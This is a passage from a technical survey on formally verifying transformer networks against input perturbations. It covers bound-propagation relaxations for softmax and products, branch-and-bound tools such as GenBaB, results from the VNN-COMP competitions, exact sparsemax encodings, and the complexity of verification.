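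The remaining slack must therefore come from elsewhere, mainly from treating the scores as separate. If two scores always equal the same number x between −1 and 1, both weights are exactly one half, but an analysis that tracks only the range of each score must allow weights from 0.12 to 0.88. Xie and Alanwar avoid treating the scores separately by using a softmax enclosure for polynomial zonotopes that preserves the coefficients the weights share. The difference between two weights is then also a set over those coefficients, which the tool can bound directly. Bonaert and colleagues had already published a sound treatment of softmax for zonotopes, although Xie and Alanwar write that the literature contained none for sets.

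### Layer normalisation

Standard layer normalisation takes the vector at one position, subtracts the mean μ of its n coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a trained number and adds another. The divisor is

σ = √( ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (xₙ − μ)²)/n + κ ),

with a tiny constant κ that prevents division by zero. Subtracting the mean is an affine operation and costs nothing. The division causes the trouble. If the computed range of xᵢ − μ includes zero, the best linear lower bound on its square that never goes negative is zero itself. When this happens in many coordinates, the lower bound on σ is close to zero and the upper bound on the output becomes enormous.

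The true σ may be far from zero. Suppose the four deviations from the mean are t, 1 − t, −t and t − 1, with t between −0.5 and 1.5. Each can be zero for some t, but they are never all zero at once, and σ is always at least 0.5. Bounding the four squares separately gives a lower bound on σ of only √κ, which is about 0.003 when κ = 0.00001. The analysis then has to allow for a division that multiplies the deviations by more than 300, when the true factor is at most 2.

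Shi and colleagues therefore removed the division from their networks and trained them with the subtraction alone. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 91.7% to 91.5% for a one-block classifier of Yelp reviews and rising from 83.0% to 83.2% on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of film reviews. The average certified ℓ₂ radius on Yelp rose from 0.019 to 0.483. Because the two networks have embeddings of different sizes, a fairer measure is the certified radius as a share of the distance to the nearest word that changes the classification. This share was 0.13% with standard normalisation and 48% without the division. With two blocks, the shares were 0.016% and 14%.

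The simplified version has been common in this research since then, and Liu and colleagues use it for their standard models. The resulting proofs hold for the modified networks and do not transfer to an ordinary transformer, which divides by σ.

### The first verifier and its radii

Shi and colleagues built their verifier on linear bound propagation, which can run forward or backward. The forward version goes through the network once and bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the input. The backward version starts at the neuron of interest and substitutes the bounds of one earlier layer at a time until it reaches the input. Backward bounds are usually tighter, because positive and negative weights can cancel before the tool computes any numerical range. But attention links every position to every other, so a fully backward analysis needs a table of coefficients for each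 pair of positions and each pair of layers, and the number of tables grows with the square of the sentence length.

One solution is to propagate bounds forward through the attention layers and backward through everything else, so the number of tables grows only in proportion to the sentence length. On small Yelp models, the fully backward version took 140 seconds and certified an average ℓ₂ radius of 0.947. The combined version took 26 seconds and certified 0.946, while the fully forward version took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599.

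The main experiments used networks with one to three blocks, four heads and 256 coordinates per word. For comparison, the researchers searched the whole vocabulary for the closest word that changes the classification when it replaces the original. The true safe radius must be smaller than the distance to that word, possibly much smaller, because a closer embedding that belongs to no word may also change the classification. The table gives average ℓ₂ distances for ten correctly classified sentences of at most 32 words.

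| Data | Blocks | Interval arithmetic | Shi and colleagues | Nearest word that changes the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| Yelp | 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| Yelp | 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |
| SST | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.454 | 0.658 |
| SST | 2 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.315 | 0.628 |
| SST | 3 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.173 | 0.590 |

With interval arithmetic, each extra block divides the radius by 300 to 1,400. Linear bounds reduce that factor to about two or three at most. The radius still shrinks with every block, but the distance to the nearest dangerous word stays about the same, so most of the shrinkage probably comes from the analysis rather than from the networks becoming more fragile.

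DeepT, by Bonaert and colleagues, replaced the linear functions with multi-norm zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope suits ℓ∞ perturbations, but its independent coefficients describe a Euclidean ball badly. In 256 dimensions, the smallest box around a ball of radius r has corners at a distance of 16r from the centre. A multi-norm zonotope has the form

c + Aφ + Bε,

where the vector φ as a whole has an ℓ₁ or ℓ₂ length of at most 1 and each entry of ε lies between −1 and 1. The first group of coefficients describes the perturbation exactly, and the relaxations of later operations add coefficients to the second group.

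Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's average certified radii are 28 times as large as those of the previous best method. However, in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) say that DeepT is much more efficient than backward propagation but doesn't produce better verification results. The two accounts are compatible if the factor of 28 is measured against a faster, looser form of bound propagation. Either way, the factor is not evidence of a gain over the tightest alternative.

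### Combining the two planes

A plane with the smallest average error can still be a poor choice for a particular proof. Huang and colleagues point out that a robustness proof depends on the worst input in the set, so the error at that input matters more than the average. They also noticed that a plane's average error depends linearly on its coefficients. Since the two upper planes have the same average error, every mixture of them does too. In the example with x and y between −1 and 1, mixing them equally gives the constant 1, which still has an average error of 1 but a largest error of 2 instead of 4. A tool can therefore search the mixtures for one that suits the proof at hand.

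Liu and colleagues arrived at the same family in a different way. Their method is called BuFFeT, for "bound fusing-based refinement for transformers". It starts from the fact that the smaller of the two upper planes U₁ and U₂ is a better bound than either alone. The minimum is not linear, however, and carrying both planes through every product would make their number grow exponentially. BuFFeT therefore writes the minimum with a ReLU:

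min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂).

If U₁ is smaller, the ReLU is zero and U₁ remains. If U₂ is smaller, the ReLU equals the difference and subtracting it leaves U₂. The larger of the two lower planes is L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁), by the same reasoning. The problem is now one that verifiers of feedforward networks have studied for years, namely how to replace a ReLU with a straight line. Only a lower bound on the ReLU is necessary, because subtracting too little from U₁ still leaves a valid upper bound. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(z). Substituting it gives

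(1 − α)U₁ + αU₂,

which is a plane again. With α = 0 it is the plane that Shi and colleagues chose, and with α = 1 it is the other one.

The rule-based version, r-BuFFeT, uses a test from feedforward verification. It computes the range of U₁ − U₂ and sets α to 0 if this range extends further below zero than above, and to 1 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the ReLU and its enclosure. However, if the tool computes the range from the same intervals for x and y that define the planes, the two ends are always plus and minus the product of the interval widths, so the result is a tie. The rule can distinguish between the planes only if the tool bounds the difference more tightly, for example by using the fact that both factors depend on the same input.

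The optimised version, o-BuFFeT, gives each product its own α and adjusts all of them together. A sentence of 32 tokens in a layer with 512 coordinates has about 524,000 products of queries and keys. The tool uses Adam, a standard algorithm for training networks, to adjust the α values so that the lower bound on the margin rises. Every choice between 0 and 1 is sound, so the tool can stop as soon as the bound is positive. In one example, o-BuFFeT started from random values and found a proof after about 100 steps, but took about 600 to overtake the bound from the fixed planes. In another, the fixed planes gave a negative margin, but o-BuFFeT found a proof after about 800 steps.

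Liu and colleagues tested both versions on 1,400 tasks, 140 for each of ten models. For each of the two review collections, they trained transformers with one, two, three and six blocks, each with eight heads and 512 coordinates. They also tested TinyBERT, a compact version of the language model BERT with four blocks and 12 heads. In each task, one word varied within an ℓ₁ ball. The baseline was Shi and colleagues' method.

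With one block, the new radii were about the same as the baseline's, or slightly larger on Yelp. This is plausible because, when only one word changes, almost all query-key products in the first block still have a constant factor. The advantage grew with depth. With six blocks, r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times as large as the baseline's, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. Typical gains were smaller. The rule-based version did worse than the baseline on a few tasks, and the optimised version on only one.

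The table shows the average time in seconds to find the certified radius for one task, on two graphics processors.

| Model | Shi and colleagues | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 1 block | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| SST, 3 blocks | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| SST, 6 blocks | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| SST, TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |
| Yelp, 6 blocks | 8.1 | 9.4 | 673 |
| Yelp, TinyBERT | 2.3 | 3.3 | 175 |

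The rule takes 10% to 70% longer than the baseline, and the optimisation takes 34 to 97 times as long, because each step takes about as long as a complete baseline run. The 140 tasks for the six-block SST model take about 38 hours, at 974 seconds each. Liu and colleagues argue that the method should scale to more complex models, since the ratio does not increase with depth. But the baseline's running time grows from 0.06 seconds for one block to 11.4 seconds for six.

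BuFFeT tightens the bounds for products but doesn't change those for softmax, so it can be combined with the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. On the three-block SST model at a fixed radius, the softmax bounds raised the computed margin by 1.2% on average, BuFFeT by 0.5% and the combination by 1.6%. These gains are much smaller than the improvements in radius on the deeper models.

Huang and colleagues also optimise mixtures of the two planes, and they add a second family based on curved bounds. For x and y between −1 and 1, their upper bound is 1 − (x − y)²/2, whose average error is two thirds of a plane's. The tool then selects a tangent to this surface that suits the proof. They report proving 85% of the cases that existing methods could not verify. Their results and BuFFeT's both suggest that earlier bounds were loose partly because of the choice of plane. Branch and bound can give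 further gains but needs much more computation.

### What a certified radius means for words

A certified radius applies to points in the embedding space, and only a few of those points are words. Replacing a word with a synonym cannot change the classification if the synonym's embedding lies inside the certified ball, but the proof does not determine whether a synonym outside it is harmless. For the three-block Yelp model, the average certified radius of 0.072 was about a fifteenth of the distance to the nearest word that changes the class, so the proof may leave out many harmless substitutions. The ball might also contain no other word, in which case the proof is correct but covers no actual substitution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that applying such balls directly to language may have limited practical significance.

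Most of these radii assume that a single word changes. When Shi and colleagues let two words change at once, the average ℓ₂ radius for the two-block Yelp model was 0.078, compared with 0.149 for one word, even though the two-word test used shorter sentences. None of these proofs covers adding, deleting or reordering words.

For language, a set that contains the embeddings of actual synonyms is more useful. Liu and colleagues mention boxes drawn around meaningful alternatives, which their tool could take as input. Bonaert and colleagues certified classifiers against attacks that can replace every word in a long sequence with any of its synonyms. Checking every combination soon becomes impractical, since 20 words with three synonyms each allow 4²⁰, or about a trillion, sentences. They estimate that enumeration would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long as their analysis on the sequences they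 tested. Their proof covers real sentences. The set also contains many points that correspond to no sentence, but these only make the proof harder to find.

The ball suits images, sound and sensor readings better than text, because small continuous changes do occur in them. A lidar reading can be off by a centimetre, but no word corresponds to an embedding halfway between "good" and "great". Liu and colleagues list transformer-based controllers among the models they plan to test next.

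## Definite answers for transformers: splitting, exact encodings and complexity limits

The verifiers for text classifiers are incomplete, meaning that they return "unknown" when their bounds are too loose. Researchers have tried to get definite answers for transformers by splitting the problem until the bounds are tight enough, and by giving an optimisation solver an exact description of the network. Theorists have studied whether any algorithm could always give a definite answer.

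### Choosing where to split

Most branch-and-bound tools for neural networks could split only ReLU neurons, so they could not tighten the bounds on the products and exponentials in attention. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to such operations. Their framework, GenBaB, is part of alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier based on linear bound propagation.

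GenBaB begins with an ordinary bound for the whole network and stops if this already proves the property. Otherwise, it works through a pool of subproblems, each of which is a list of ranges for the neurons that feed nonlinear operations:

1. Take a subproblem from the pool and choose a neuron and a point within its range.
2. Split the range at that point, which gives two smaller subproblems.
3. Compute a lower bound on the margin for each of them.
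4. Discard those with a positive bound and return the rest to the pool.

Once the pool of subproblems is empty, the property holds for every input. If time runs out first, the result is "unknown". A GPU handles many subproblems at once.

The middle of a range is often a poor place to split. For the exponential function between 0 and 4, the area between a chord above the curve and the best tangent below it is 81.6. Splitting at 2 reduces the total area to 24.8, but splitting at 2.6 reduces it to 18.9, because the function curves most at the upper end. Before verification starts, GenBaB searches for the split point that minimises the total area for each of a fine grid of ranges between −5 and 5, and stores the results in a table. Building the table took about 12 minutes for a vision transformer (a transformer that reads patches of an image), and GenBaB can reuse it for any number of images.

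To choose the neuron, GenBaB needs to know how much each possible split would improve the final bound. Computing that bound for every candidate would take too long, so the tool estimates it with a shortcut. During the initial calculation, it saves linear functions of the network's input x that bound each neuron z from above and below. To assess a split of z, it recalculates only the relaxations of the operations that z feeds directly. This gives a bound of the form

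margin ≥ Az + c.

The tool then replaces z with its saved lower bound if A is positive, or its saved upper bound if A is negative. The result is a linear function of x, whose minimum over the input set is easy to compute. An older heuristic for ReLU networks dropped the linear term instead of propagating it back to the input, so its estimates were cruder.

After a split, GenBaB updates the range of the split neuron and keeps the other neurons' ranges from the initial calculation. The old ranges are still valid because a subproblem contains no new inputs. They may be wider than necessary, since narrowing one neuron's range usually narrows the ranges of the neurons after it, but recomputing them for every subproblem would be slow.

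The new bound also takes the split into account. If a subproblem requires z ≤ p, then z − p is never positive there, so adding β(z − p) to the margin cannot raise it for any β ≥ 0. A lower bound on the sum is therefore also a lower bound on the margin, and the tool adjusts β to make that bound as high as possible.

The choice of neuron and split point can greatly affect how many cases the tool proves. On a small image classifier with GeLU activations, a smooth relative of ReLU common in transformers, it proved 44 of 100 difficult cases without splitting and 64 with the older heuristic and splits in the middle. The new way of choosing neurons raised this to 74, and adding the table of split points raised it to 82. On a network five times as wide, however, the older approach and the full method each proved 39 cases, compared with 27 without splitting.

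### Why a product stays nonlinear after a split

Let x and y both lie between −1 and 1. A plane that bounds the product xy can be off by as much as 4, which is the width of one range times the width of the other. Splitting x at zero halves the width of its range, so the largest error falls to 2 in each half. One split brings a ReLU neuron's error to zero, but xy remains nonlinear after a split because x and y both still vary. To reduce the largest error to 0.01, a tool could cut x alone into 400 pieces, or cut x and y into 20 pieces each, which also makes 400 combinations.

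In a ReLU network, splitting ends once every neuron's input has a fixed sign, but no finite number of splits removes all the slack from products and exponentials. GenBaB is therefore not complete, unlike the best tools for ReLU networks, though it can still prove a property once the remaining slack is smaller than the margin.

GenBaB makes products somewhat easier to handle in two ways. First, it splits neurons rather than operations. Each coordinate of a query is multiplied by the matching coordinate of every key, so a single split tightens the bounds on all of those products. Second, it optimises the mixture of the two planes that bound each product, as BuFFeT did two years later.

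### Results on vision transformers

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on four small vision transformers that sort 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. The models have one or two layers and three or six attention heads. Each colour value could change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The researchers had trained the models on images altered to mislead them, a method called adversarial training, because ordinary networks are so easily misled that a proof is possible only for much smaller changes.

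The test set excludes images for which basic linear bounds already gave a proof, and images for which projected gradient descent found a counterexample. This attack repeatedly alters the image in the direction that most reduces the margin. The remaining 300 difficult cases each had a time limit of 300 seconds. The table shows how many of them each method proved. DeepT is the zonotope verifier for transformers by Bonaert and colleagues.

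| Layers, heads | Cases | DeepT | Optimised linear bounds | Splitting ReLUs only | Splitting all nonlinearities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Splitting raised the share of cases proved from 7% to 81%. These figures cover only the difficult cases, so they understate the share of all images the tool can verify. Almost all the gain came from splitting the ReLU neurons in the feedforward parts of the transformer. Splitting these alone proved 235 cases, and also splitting the products, exponentials and other operations raised the total to 242.

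Results for LSTMs support the same conclusion. An LSTM is an older network that reads a sequence one element at a time, multiplies its memory by learned gates, and uses sigmoid and tanh functions instead of ReLUs. On two LSTMs for the same photographs, splitting increased the number of proofs only from 16 to 20 and from 9 to 14, out of 100 cases each. Branch and bound therefore seems to help transformers mainly where they resemble feedforward networks, though other differences between the networks may have contributed to these results.

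GenBaB also worked less well on larger attention networks. It was tested on 500 images for each of the three digit-recognition networks from Wei and colleagues, with pixel changes of up to 0.02. Among the images for which an attack had not ruled out a proof, GenBaB proved 450 of 463 for the smallest network, 455 of 479 for the medium one and 232 of 482 for the largest.

### Vision transformers in the verification competition

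The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) compares tools on single evaluations of a network, without a physical system in a loop. Its vision transformer benchmark contains two models with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. One has two layers and divides each CIFAR-10 image into four patches, and the other has three layers and uses 16 patches. Both have three attention heads and classify about 60% of unaltered images correctly. The designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is affine after training because it divides by a stored constant instead of the spread of the current input.

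The benchmark has 200 cases, 100 for each model, again with changes of up to 1/255 in every colour value and with the easiest cases removed. Each tool has 100 seconds per case. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report results on this benchmark for only three of the seven competing tools. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved 125 cases. PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, proved 83, and NeuralSAT, which combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers, proved 67.

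No tool found a counterexample, so alpha-beta-CROWN left 75 cases without a definite answer. The scoring rules treat timeouts, errors and "unknown" alike. The designers had already removed almost every image for which an attack with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each succeeded. The 75 network-image pairs may all be safe, or some may have counterexamples that are hard to find.

The alpha-beta-CROWN team designed this benchmark, which may give its tool some advantage. The next table compares the tool's results on several benchmarks from the same year. "Solved" includes proofs and counterexamples.

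| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance, ReLU networks | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| CIFAR-100, convolutional networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional network | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| Image generators, including vision transformers | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 | 100% |

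The vision transformers were about as difficult as convolutional networks with more than 30 times as many parameters. The comparison is rough because the networks were trained differently and the cases have different specifications, but it suggests that parameter count is a poor predictor of difficulty.

The number of varying inputs strongly affects whether a tool can split the input ranges. The image generators turn a distance and four random numbers into a picture of a vehicle on a road, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The tools have to prove or refute that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. A tool can split the ranges of these five inputs because halving each one gives only 32 boxes, whereas halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image would give about 10⁹²⁵. Three tools solved all 21 cases, proving nine and refuting twelve.

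*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which used the same two vision transformers, number of cases and time limit. The benchmark moved from the extended track to the regular track, which requires votes from at least half of the participants. Eight of the 13 tools entered this benchmark. Alpha-beta-CROWN came first in the competition overall, followed by Vibecheck, which its developers wrote in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code.

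A "verified" result can be wrong if the software that produces it is faulty. One 2025 benchmark consisted of 50 cases on ReLU networks, each with a hidden counterexample, so a correct tool could not prove any of them safe. NeuralSAT declared 12 of them safe and CORA declared 18 safe. The vision transformer benchmark would not reveal a similar error, because its designers removed the cases with known counterexamples. Some entrants, including the tool NNV, also offer a statistical method that scales to larger networks but gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

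### An exact encoding with sparsemax

Another way to get a definite answer is to write the whole network as a set of equations and inequalities and use a solver to find the smallest input change that alters the output. Liao and colleagues did this in *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) for transformers that use sparsemax instead of softmax.

Sparsemax also converts scores into weights that are never negative and sum to 1. It chooses the list of weights that is closest to the list of scores in Euclidean distance. The weight for score sᵢ is

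pᵢ = max(sᵢ − τ, 0),

where the threshold τ takes whatever value makes the weights sum to 1. For the scores 1, 0.6 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Softmax would give about 0.53, 0.35 and 0.12. Sparsemax can ignore a position completely, whereas softmax always gives it some weight.

For an exact analysis, the advantage is that sparsemax is piecewise linear. Each weight is a ReLU of sᵢ − τ, and a solver can represent a ReLU exactly with a variable b that must be 0 or 1. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then y = ReLU(z) is equivalent to

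y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ub and y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

These force y to equal z when b = 1 and to equal zero when b = 0. The affine maps are already linear equations. The remaining operations, the products of queries with keys and of weights with values, become quadratic equations.

The result is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program. It minimises the distance between a new input x and the original x₀, subject to the network's equations and the condition that another class scores at least as high as the correct one. The minimum is the exact distance to the nearest misclassification, whereas bound propagation gives only a lower bound on that distance.

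Liao and colleagues applied the method to lane departure warning, in which a network uses recent driving data to predict whether a car is about to leave its lane. They added two preprocessing steps that made the solver much faster. They also compared small transformers with ordinary feedforward networks on the same task and found that the transformers were not necessarily more robust.

The encoding grows quickly. With 16 positions, each head has 256 attention weights, and each weight needs its own 0-or-1 variable. If queries, keys and values have 16 coordinates, the head also contains 8,192 products. The encoding removes the error from softmax, but the products remain difficult. Solvers for such programs typically enclose each product with the same four planes that transformer verifiers use, then split the ranges and repeat, so "exact" means exact up to a small numerical tolerance.

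It also requires a network trained with sparsemax. Replacing the softmax in a trained model would change its outputs, so a proof for the modified model would not apply to the original.

Later work has mostly kept softmax and improved the bounds. None of the 13 tool descriptions from the 2026 competition mentions sparsemax or quadratic programs. Several tools use exact solvers, but for linear constraints with 0-or-1 variables, and alpha-beta-CROWN uses them only for smaller networks. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools seem to be converging on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on GPUs.

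### Complexity of ReLU networks

Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. In 2021, Sälzer and Lange repaired some flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is hard even for networks with a single layer.

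Deciding whether a counterexample exists is in NP because a short hint is enough to check that one does. The hint gives the sign of each ReLU's input. With those signs fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can find a counterexample among the inputs that produce those signs or rule one out.

To show that the problem is hard, it is enough to translate logical formulas into networks. The problem 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron

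ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 otherwise. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 but positive in between, so it can exclude inputs that are neither true nor false. A network with one neuron per clause and two per variable can therefore represent the whole formula. If a fast algorithm could verify every ReLU network, it could also solve every 3-SAT problem, and no such algorithm is known.

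Verifying transformers is no easier than verifying these ReLU networks, at least when the transformer has no normalisation. If the value matrix is zero, attention contributes nothing and the block reduces to its ReLU network.

### Exponentials and Tarski's problem

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the correct answer, however long it takes. Verification of ReLU networks is decidable because there are finitely many linear cases. It is uncertain whether verification is decidable for networks with exponentials.

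In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023), Isac and colleagues proved that verification is decidable for networks with a particular set of smooth activation functions if and only if the answer to a question posed by the logician Alfred Tarski is yes. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. He asked whether such an algorithm exists when statements may also include the exponential function, which was still an open problem in 2023. The theorem assumes a fixed number of inputs and exact real arithmetic.

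Tarski's original algorithm covers the sparsemax transformers, which contain only products and piecewise linear functions. An algorithm that also handled the exponential function would cover softmax transformers with a fixed number of positions, because softmax and normalisation consist of exponentials, divisions and roots.

The missing algorithm matters less in practice than it may appear. Suppose the input set is a closed box and the margin is a continuous function on it. If the smallest margin is positive, splitting the box finely enough eventually gives a positive lower bound on every piece. If it is negative, a fine enough grid of test points eventually finds a counterexample. The search can go on forever only if the smallest margin is exactly zero. An engineer could avoid this case by requiring a small safety margin and accepting "unknown" for anything closer to zero. Isac and colleagues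 also proved that an approximate version of the reachability problem is NP-complete, so allowing some error doesn't make the problem easy.

### Inputs of unlimited length

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) considers whether a given transformer encoder accepts at least one input. Verifying a safety property amounts to answering this question when the encoder accepts exactly the inputs that violate the property.

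They proved that the question is undecidable for the kind of encoder theorists use to study what transformers can compute. These encoders read inputs of any length and have no fixed limit on numerical precision. Roughly, a long enough input can record every step of another computation, and the encoder can check the record. A general verifier would then have to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

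If numbers have a fixed width, as in a quantised model, attention can no longer distinguish arbitrarily many positions, and the problem becomes decidable. Some cases are still NEXPTIME-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. This makes them provably harder than any problem in NP.

The table lists each theorem's assumptions and shows whether the result still applies to a policy that reads a fixed number of positions and computes with finite precision.

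| Networks | Input length | Numbers | Result | Fixed context, finite precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU networks | Fixed | Exact | NP-complete | Still hard as networks grow |
| Certain smooth activations | Fixed | Exact | Decidable only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer | Does not apply |
| Transformer encoders | Unlimited | Unlimited precision | Undecidable | Does not apply |
| Transformer encoders | Unlimited | Fixed width | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard in some cases | Does not apply |

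Such a policy has finitely many possible inputs, so a program could in principle run it on all of them. In practice there are far too many. Even changing each colour value by at most one step gives up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, versions of a single CIFAR-10 image. The search for a counterexample is also in NP, because checking a proposed input takes only one run of the network. Exhaustive checking also works in principle for a policy that accepts histories of varying length up to some maximum, since the program can check each length in turn.

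Finite precision also makes it harder to state what a proof covers, because different machines may round the same network's results differently. The organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that violated a specification on one type of hardware but satisfied it on another. For 2026, they standardised the software that checks counterexamples and added a separate category for outputs within 0.0001 of a violation. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that these changes make the verdicts reproducible but cannot settle borderline cases for every implementation.

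### What stops the tools in practice

NP-completeness describes how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with their size, and the cases engineers care about may be much easier. In 2025, three tools solved every instance in the competition's benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas, which are translated into ReLU networks much as in the construction above. Each formula has at most 100 variables, and formulas that small are also easy for modern logic solvers.

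Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, but tools have improved a great deal on the collision-avoidance networks, which have 300 ReLU neurons each. When researchers first verified these networks, some properties took days and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case.

The difficulty also depends on how a network is written. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons whose inputs can take either sign. In 2025, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 78% of a benchmark of original and rewritten networks, including rewritten versions of the collision-avoidance networks.

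Training also affects how often verification times out. In the 2026 report, alpha-beta-CROWN was tested on six convolutional networks that their developer had trained to be easy to verify, with 10,000 cases per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds per case. It timed out on 5% of cases overall. For CIFAR-10 networks trained and tested at a radius of 2/255, the timeout rate was 6.6% for the narrower network and 14.3% for the wider one. At 8/255, it was 1.3% for both. The larger radius probably required training that made the networks easier to bound, but their accuracy on unaltered images was about 57%, compared with about 84% at the smaller radius.

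How well branch and bound works depends heavily on how loose the bounds are before the first split. If the initial lower bound on the margin is −1 and each level of splitting raises it by 0.1, the tool needs ten levels, or about a thousand subproblems. If the initial bound is −2, it needs 20 levels, or about a million subproblems. Bounds on real networks don't improve this evenly, but Shi and colleagues saw a similar effect in two networks with sigmoid and tanh activations. Splitting produced no additional proofs for either network. They attribute this to loose initial bounds, which may be due to the networks not having been trained for robustness.

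Splitting is less effective for transformers because attention loosens the initial bounds and each split of a product removes only part of its error. The competition's two vision transformers have at most 16 patches and three layers, yet 75 of the 200 cases were still unresolved after 100 seconds. The tools ran out of time because too many subproblems still had bounds below zero. The undecidability theorems do not apply to these models, since both read images of a fixed size.

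## Language models: what happens as transformers grow

Many newer robot policies use a pretrained language model as their backbone and feed it images and instructions. GPT-2, which is small by current standards, has 12 blocks and 124 million parameters, while the vision transformers in the verification competition have at most three layers and 76,000 parameters. Researchers, most of them at the Technical University of Munich, have addressed this gap in two ways. Some analyse deeper but very narrow transformers from input to output, and others bound individual parts of pretrained models.

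### How the cost grows

A language model reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For n tokens, each attention head computes n² scores, and each score is a sum of m products, where m is the number of coordinates in a query. A layer with h heads therefore computes n²hm query-key products. GPT-2 has 12 heads with 64 coordinates each, which gives the following numbers for one layer.

| | 16 tokens | 256 tokens |
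|---|---|---|
| Scores | 3,072 | 786,432 |
| Query-key products | 196,608 | 50,331,648 |
| Entries in the generator matrix | 151 million | 38.7 billion |
| Memory at four bytes per entry | 0.6 GB | 155 GB |

With 16 times as many tokens, computing the attention scores requires 256 times as many products. Averaging the values requires the same number again. In GPT-2 and most other language models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, which roughly halves the number of products. An image cut into a 16 by 16 grid of patches takes up 256 tokens.

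The last two rows assume that every coordinate of every token can vary independently. A zonotope then needs 768 generators for each token, and each generator has 768 entries for every token in the sequence. Most of these entries are zero at first, but attention mixes the tokens and fills them in. The relaxations of softmax and the activation functions add more generators in every block. A tool can save memory by merging many small generators into a box, but this discards the coefficients they share, which increases dependency loss.

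Adding blocks makes the reachable sets larger as well as slower to compute. In Shi and colleagues' tests on models with one to three blocks, each extra block roughly halved the certified radius. If this continued, the radius would be about 2,000 times smaller for a 12-block model than for a single block, and about 34 million times smaller for a 26-block model. Tests on up to three blocks are weak evidence for such an extrapolation, but errors that multiply from block to block soon make the radius too small to be useful.

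### Polynomial zonotopes

Ladner, Mhadhbi and Althoff extended polynomial zonotopes to transformers in 2025. These sets suit attention because the product of two polynomials is another polynomial. If x = 1 + ε and y = 2 − ε, then xy = 2 + ε − ε², and a polynomial zonotope stores this expression exactly.

But the number of terms grows very quickly. A polynomial of degree 2 in 64 coefficients has up to 2,145 terms. If the next block multiplies two such polynomials, the result has degree 4 and up to 814,385 terms. Multiplying two of those results gives degree 8 and up to about 12 billion terms. Zhang, Huang and colleagues write in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) that Ladner, Mhadhbi and Althoff found the method intractable at the scale of BERT, and attribute this to generators that accumulate with depth.

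Softmax still needs a relaxation. One that divides by a sum of exponentials works only if the computed lower bound on the sum stays above zero, and Xie and Alanwar point out that this fails when the scores vary widely. They work with the logarithm instead. For three positions, with d₁ = s₂ − s₁ and d₂ = s₃ − s₁, the first weight is

p₁ = σ(−d₁ − softplus(d₂ − d₁)),

where softplus(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ) and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both functions are finite for every input, so the calculation never divides by a range that contains zero. Extending the formula to longer inputs takes another softplus for each additional position, and each one adds its own relaxation error.

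### Fairness certificates for up to ten blocks

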